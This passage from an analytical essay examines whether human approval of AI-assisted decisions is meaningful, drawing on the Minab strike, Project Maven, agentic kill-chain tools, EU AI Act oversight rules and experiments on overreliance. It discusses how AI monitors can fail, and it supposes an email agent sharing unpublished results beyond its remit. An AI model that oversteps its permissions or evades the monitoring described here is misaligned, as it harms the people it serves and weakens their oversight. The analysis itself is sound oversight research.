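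The number of strikes per day matters too, even if AI doesn't change how carefully people review each one. Suppose that one target file in 500 is dangerously out of date and that reviewers catch half of those files. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will act on an outdated file about once every ten days, and one that strikes 1,000 a day will do so about once a day. If both forces strike the same list of targets without rechecking any files, they will make the same number of mistakes, but the slower force has more time to discover its first mistake and recheck the remaining files.

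Both readings can be partly right. Nothing in the public record shows that AI first identified the school as a target. According to Particle News's summary of CNN's reporting, a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school since at least 2016. People were responsible for updating that database. Whether other people would catch the mistake before the strike depended on how many there were, how much time they had and what they expected the software to check. If Bloomberg's sources are right, AI had changed at least those expectations.

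The Pentagon may respond by using more AI. Investigators identified the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, and the military hopes that AI will close these gaps. A program that compared the latest satellite image of each target with the image in its file would have had a good chance of detecting a new football pitch, and fatigue wouldn't affect it after 400 files. But some staff had already expected Maven to do roughly this, and more automatic checks could make people even less inclined to look for themselves. Linking the two databases would have shown the analyst's note to the people who needed it, without any AI.

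Hudson notes that the Pentagon gave Maven long-term status while it was still investigating the strike. The Pentagon has not announced an equally clear requirement that people slow down when the information is doubtful.

### Earlier strikes in Syria and Somalia

Maven's advocates claim it makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian harm, Shabibi (2026) looked for evidence of this in the system's early years and found none.

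In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that the soldiers watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew the right arm off a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people then attacked because they misjudged who was in it.

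Airwars also compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, and the last row of this table is derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
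| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore came from the additional strikes, and about 19 from the higher rate.

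The comparison can't show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may not have involved Maven. Maven might even have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

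The death rate per strike also doesn't fully measure Maven's effect. If the software helped US forces find more targets, it could have led to more strikes and contributed to more deaths, even while making each strike safer. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know which strikes used AI and what the commander saw before approving each one.

### When an agent does the interpreting

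At Minab and in Syria, people still did much of the interpretation, even if they did it badly. LLM-based agents could take over more of it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes plans for agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic says she thinks some of these agents are incompatible with human judgment. She is mainly concerned with agents that combine battlefield data, analyse intelligence or manage a battle. She argues that four features that make such agents useful also move judgment away from people.

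The first is initiative. If a drone's camera gives an unclear picture, an agent can send another sensor without asking anybody, and it can decide when to consult a human. Older systems consult a human at fixed points, such as when their confidence falls below a set level. An agent might instead use a record of an earlier case in which tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle, and continue despite low confidence. It would then be deciding when the evidence is good enough, which is a large part of judgment.

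The second is interpretation. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and intercepted fuel requests suggest a different number. An agent could infer that the mismatch itself matters, whereas an older system might average the numbers or discard some. But language models are partly random and hard to inspect, so the commander may be unable to find out why the agent reached that conclusion.

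Agents also pursue goals by breaking them into smaller ones. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" could set itself surveillance and interception tasks and reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar. It would then be interpreting the commander's instruction in a situation the commander may not have foreseen.

Finally, an agent's memory changes with experience. An agent might raise its estimate of the danger in a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. The same scene can therefore lead to different recommendations on different days. An observer who disagrees with a recommendation can't easily tell whether the agent made a mistake or used information she doesn't have.

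Davidovic then proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment has to be a key part of the ordinary explanation of why something happened. It should be one of the first things we would mention if someone asked why a missile hit this building and not another. It isn't enough that the strike would not have happened without a person's approval. This is much the same distinction as the one between causal influence and authorship.

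By this standard, final approval often matters little. Which target a force strikes depends mostly on the mission's purpose and the data about possible targets. If agents turn that purpose into sub-goals and decide which data the commander sees, their work explains the outcome much better than the commander's approval does.

### Objections to Davidovic's argument

One objection Davidovic considers is that people can exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test an agent. She accepts that a human doesn't have to make every decision, but replies that human judgment can be too far removed from a result to explain it. If an agent rewrites its sub-goals as the battle changes and draws on memories it formed after testing, neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions will explain what it does. Her reply is convincing for agents with that much freedom but less convincing for an agent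 that only matches radar tracks, and she allows that some military agents could remain under human control.

Davidovic gives more weight to the objection that people could supervise the agents while they work, but she thinks the agents would process too much, too fast, for anyone to follow. The supervisor would need another AI system to monitor the agents and interpret their activity. The human would then be judging whether the agents were behaving normally rather than whether a building is a school. People can sometimes reconstruct an agent's reasoning afterwards, as the experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did. That could improve the next decision, but it comes too late for anyone the strike has already hit.

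The third objection is that a human still decides whether to strike. Davidovic answers with a comparison. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves he was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. Although she made the final decision, we would explain the mistake by pointing to the evidence the officer left out.

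The comparison works well for mistakes, but it may prove too much. Prosecutors always depend on evidence that other people have selected, and we don't usually conclude that their judgment is ineffectual. Davidovic's best answer is probably that investigators in the murder case can still find a human judgment behind the mistake, because the officer chose what to leave out and can be made to answer for it. If an agent had selected the evidence, investigators might never find a person whose reasons explained the mistake. Her argument is therefore stronger as a claim that *nobody's* judgment explains the outcome than as a claim that the commander's doesn't.

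The Minab strike fits her standard. If a person approved it, as Cooper insisted, that approval explains very little about why it hit a school. An old database entry and a note in the wrong system explain much more. But this didn't require an LLM-based agent to be in charge. Badly kept files can make final approval nearly meaningless, and agents would add a new way for that to happen.

It is also unclear how many agents like those that worry Davidovic are in use. Her main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril, and she acknowledges that there is no public evidence that it has a language model at its core. Her argument is compatible with the view of Goldfarb and Lindsay, who expect AI to make human judgment more important in war. An army can need human judgment more and still organise its work so that this judgment has less effect.

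Davidovic considers a ban on using these agents to combine battlefield data and manage battles, but thinks it is unrealistic. She would rather governments stop treating human approval as a central safeguard where it can't work, because they may otherwise neglect better safeguards, such as tougher testing and restrictions that the language model can't reinterpret.

### "Context-appropriate human judgment and control"

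The safeguard she criticises is prominent in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Davidovic quotes the draft text of 18 December 2025, under which "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is necessary to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The main requirements of that law are that attackers distinguish military targets from civilians, do not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and take precautions to spare civilians.

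The last of these is the most relevant to Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. On an ordinary reading, the law requires checking whether the recorded description of a target is still accurate.

"Context-appropriate" doesn't specify when people have to exercise their judgment. Davidovic reports growing agreement that they can do so before they deploy a weapon, so a weapon that later selects its own targets might still comply. This flexibility makes sense for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, where nobody has time to approve each shot, but it also lets governments agree on the phrase while meaning quite different things by it. The United States and China reportedly reached an understanding in November that humans must be involved in military decisions, but it has the same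 weakness.

The UN talks also concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Maven isn't such a weapon, because a person approves each strike, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave it largely unaffected. REAIM, a separate international process on military AI, has a wider scope. Its expert commission considered systems from design to use and warned in 2025 of a "potential erosion of human judgment" in decisions about force. Within that scope, governments could ask who checked the target file and how old it was, as well as who approved the strike.

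## Can rules and design keep human judgment effective?

A board member's signature on a ward closure doesn't show whether they studied the decision for a month or glanced at a summary. To make approval more meaningful, lawmakers and designers need to know how these two kinds of approval differ. An influential answer comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. By 2018 many governments and scholars agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but policymakers had no detailed theory of what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it precisely enough for engineers to design for it.

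They don't think being in the loop is enough. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but may lack the information or options to change anything important. They propose two conditions that a system must meet.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would behave differently if either were different. One example of a system that fails this condition is a program trained to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

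The *tracing* condition is that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but she is responsible for the crash because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails this condition to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to somebody's reasons but not to her own.

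Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. People can control a system from a distance if its design and the rules around it keep it responsive to their reasons. A system can meet both conditions and still pursue bad goals.

### An approver who sees only a summary

Suppose the chair of the hospital board gets a one-page AI summary that recommends closing the geriatric ward because demand is low. To test for tracking, we can ask what the software would have recommended if the circumstances had been different. If the beds are empty because nurses left, and the software has no staffing data, it would have recommended closure however many patients needed the ward. It is tracking empty beds, much as the image program tracked snow. We can also ask whether the recommendation would have changed if the hospital had cared more about how far frail patients travel. If the supplier fixed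 how much each factor counts, the recommendation would have stayed the same, so the software isn't tracking the hospital's priorities.

The chair can't learn this from the summary, because it may look the same whether the analysis left out staffing or covered it and found no problem. But she could change a fact or a priority, rerun the analysis and see whether the answer is different.

She also fails the tracing condition, as does everyone else involved. It requires one person who understands both what the software can miss and that people will hold them responsible for the result. She knows people will hold her responsible for the closure, but she doesn't know what the software can miss. An engineer at the supplier may know exactly what it can miss but never have imagined that anyone would blame him for a closed ward.

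That one person doesn't have to be on the board. If the engineer did accept his responsibility, and the software tracked the reasons of whoever wrote the hospital's rules, the arrangement could meet both conditions while the board understood nothing. So meaningful human control, in this sense, doesn't guarantee that the board is the author of its decision. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) adapts tracing to AI-assisted writing and comes closer to authorship, because it asks whether the person directing the AI understood the result and endorses it as their own. The chair could test herself this way by putting the summary away and trying to explain why the ward is half empty.

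### What European law requires

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to recruit staff and those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Suppliers have to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a recruiter with an AI-ranked shortlist, the list would mean roughly this:

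| What an overseer must be able to do | What that could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Know that it learned from old hiring records, and notice odd results |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that she may accept the ranking too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a high score measures |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview someone with a low rank |
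| Interrupt the system | Stop it safely if it malfunctions |

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

A recruiter who could do everything in the table would contribute much more than a signature. But Article 14 contains no test of whether overseers catch mistakes. Knowing about bias is also a weak defence, since warnings made no difference in Naaman's experiments with opinionated writing assistants. And the recruiter has to interpret the system's output, which is a smaller job than interpreting the situation. She could do it perfectly and, like the recruiter Walton imagined, never question the firm's definition of merit.

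These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The Act will cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A private firm that buys recruitment software in 2026 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid Article 14 indefinitely.

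The rule will probably not cover two of the cases where human judgment matters most. The Act excludes purely military systems, and its list of high-risk uses probably does not include software that helps a board decide which ward to close.

### When an overseer protects the system

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that rules like this can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they mostly can't. The policies then legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm without having to defend it, because a human will be watching, and both the agency and the supplier can blame that human when something goes wrong. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*,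 makes a similar complaint: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting one, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the case. For example, an agency that wanted AI-ranked shortlists might have to give its recruiters some deliberately faulty shortlists and count how many they noticed.

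This would be demanding, and it could delay systems that make better decisions than tired officials. Benefits offices don't have to prove that their staff are accurate before opening. Green's argument is most persuasive when human oversight is the main reason to think a doubtful system is safe, and less so when there is good evidence that the human and the AI work well together, as in AI-supported breast screening in Sweden.

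In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who oversee automated systems to the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had changed their job.

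A law that names the board chair as overseer, but gives her neither the staffing data nor the time to look at it, would make her responsible without the relevant knowledge and capacity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that holding people responsible in this way is unfair and may also fail in court.

But a board shouldn't escape blame just because it knew little. If it chose to buy software it couldn't check and to allow four minutes for each closure, it is responsible for those choices, much as the drunk driver is responsible for drinking. The junior manager whom the board told to sign the form is much closer to what Elish describes.

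### Promises from November 2026

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks recorded that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

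Bessent's version doesn't specify which decisions count, at what stage a person has to be involved, how much that person has to do or how either country would verify the other's compliance. Like the "context-appropriate" judgment in the UN weapons talks, it could cover almost anything. The strike on the school in Minab would have met Bessent's standard if a person approved it, as Admiral Cooper's statement implies.

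On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Countries have not yet agreed what control means, who would carry out the checks or whether the compact would be binding.

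The parts on disclosure and independent checks could matter more than the part on oversight. Almost any government can say that a human is in control of its AI. If it also had to publish what that person saw before a serious mistake, and how long they had to look at it, outsiders could judge whether the claim was true.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Designers can try to change what people do just before they approve something. Doctors have long used "cognitive forcing functions" such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which interrupt a quick judgment and make them think again. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

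They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs, which made them ask for the advice, choose for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to replace.

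| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so deciding before seeing the AI's answer was not significantly better than having to wait for it.

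Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy over all the questions, which implies that it did some harm when the AI was right. Based on the averages in the table, people got about 67% of those questions right with forcing and about 72% with only an explanation. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects held for other systems, forcing would raise average accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time (19/24 ≈ 0.79). This estimate is rough because the 5-point loss could be due to chance. But it suggests that as AI improves, the case for forcing will depend more on preventing rare, unusually harmful mistakes and less on raising average accuracy.

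### Questioning an AI's plan

A strategy is harder to check than a plate of food. In an experiment closer to the work of a board, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. Each plan came with a draft based on it. The researchers had put a wrong step in one plan, left a necessary step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third.

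After a first look at the plan, one group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to choose the most critical step and work out what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the error.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The group asked this question accepted faulty plans least often, but it did significantly better only than the group that imagined a step failing, not than people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that asking about assumptions works better than imagining a failure, but weak evidence that either exercise works better than none.

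A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. This may be a coding mistake, because the same analysis also reversed the finding that people were less accurate on the tasks with errors, as swapping "accurate" and "inaccurate" would do. Until that is resolved, it would be unwise to build a safeguard on this result.

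Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 12 other people are more encouraging. When asked about assumptions, one interviewee noticed that the plan prioritized one stakeholder's perspective although the task hadn't called for it. The board needs to notice this kind of thing in a closure plan, and a search for factual errors would not find it.

### Rival explanations and AI critics

A person who sees only one explanation has nothing to compare it with. The interview study *Many roads lead to Rome* takes its title from a physician's complaint that AI "only shows me one road". In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose showing people several explanations. A designer would have one AI agent in a group play devil's advocate, and would display the agents' disagreements on the screen instead of having them settle on one answer. A board would read two explanations for a half-empty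 ward, that demand fell and that nurses left, with the evidence for each, and would have to choose between them.

Xu and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may stage a debate without really disagreeing. Their paper proposes the design but doesn't test it on users. Two well-written explanations might also confuse people, or lead them to pick whichever they read first.

AI could instead criticise what people have written. The ward manager would draft her own explanation of the empty beds, and the AI would look for flaws in it. This has an advantage over having her criticise an AI's draft, because suggestions people see while still working out what to say seem to influence which ideas they pursue. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model acting as a critic improved people's critical thinking. It would be more useful to know whether people who draft first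 make better decisions at work and still draft first after the first month.

### Who would put up with it?

Forcing people to think takes time, and the total depends on how many decisions they make. For the officials who have 54 seconds for each benefit claim, a 30-second wait would take more than half of that time. A hospital board that closes a ward once every few years could easily spend an afternoon examining the assumptions behind the plan. Forcing people to think is therefore most practical for the big strategic decisions where nobody can quickly check the results. For routine cases, an agency could require it only for a random sample and for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong.

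People also dislike forcing designs. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants found these designs more complex, and people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. This gives suppliers who want satisfied customers a reason to leave forcing designs out, and busy managers a reason to switch them off. Employers may have to supply some of the motivation, since Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more bad advice when they got money and feedback for right answers.

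The benefits may also go mostly to people who need them least. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, an increase that could be due to chance. But on the easier task of finding the ingredient, both groups gained about equally.

### Setting the terms in advance

None of these designs suits an AI agent that takes hundreds of small actions a day. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose agent answers her email. If she approves every message, she might as well write them herself. If she only looks at overall patterns, she may find out too late that the agent has been sharing unpublished results.

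They propose that she do much of her judging beforehand. She would write down the rules and values the agent must respect and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she would read its records and reasons, and revise the instructions. A human assistant would pick up many of these values through training and conversation, but an agent may not, so she has to spell them out. Baum and colleagues use self-driving cars to show why larger purposes need attention. A car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

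In their view, she would owe others an explanation for any harm the agent did, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This partly avoids Elish's problem, since the person who must answer for the agent is the one who set its terms.

A hospital board could remain the author of its decisions in the same way, by settling its priorities before software recommends which ward to close. But people often discover what they care about only when they face a particular case, and Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the danger of an illusion of control. If a busy board also asks an AI to draft its values, it will again be approving a summary, this time of what it is supposed to care about.

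### Can AI help people check AI?

Somebody still has to read the agent's records, and there will usually be too many for people to read. The obvious solution is to have a second AI read them and flag what people should check. Whether this helps depends largely on whether the second AI makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 hospital referrals a week and gets 50 wrong. A doctor who skims all 1,000 catches ten of the mistakes. If a checking program flags 40 of the mistakes, along with 60 correct referrals, and the doctor reads only those 100, she has ten times as long for each and catches 36 mistakes instead of ten. But if the checker shares the agent's model and blind spots, it might flag only eight of the 50. Even if she reads the flagged files just as carefully, she will catch about seven, fewer than when she skimmed everything, and she will probably feel more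 confident.

She can guard against this by also reading some files that the checker passed. In the bad case, a random sample of 50 would contain at least one mistake about 90% of the time. This works only if she can recognise a mistake without help, so she needs to maintain a skill she could otherwise lose by relying on the software.

The help is also more useful when it gives people specific facts they can check instead of a verdict. If the checker reports "no problems found", the chair has to trust a second machine about the first, which leaves her even further removed from what is happening on the ward. If it reports that eleven nurses have left since March and that the summary omits this, she can ask the ward manager whether it is true. Similarly, an old and a new satellite image side by side would have let a reviewer see the football pitch in Minab for herself, whereas she would have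 had to take a green tick on trust.

Even a checker that supplies evidence influences which questions people ask. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the assumptions that people could choose from. They could also enter their own, but someone who only picked from the list was criticising the model's plans with objections it had supplied. A person who relies on AI criticism also has to decide which objections should stop the plan, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed to do this.
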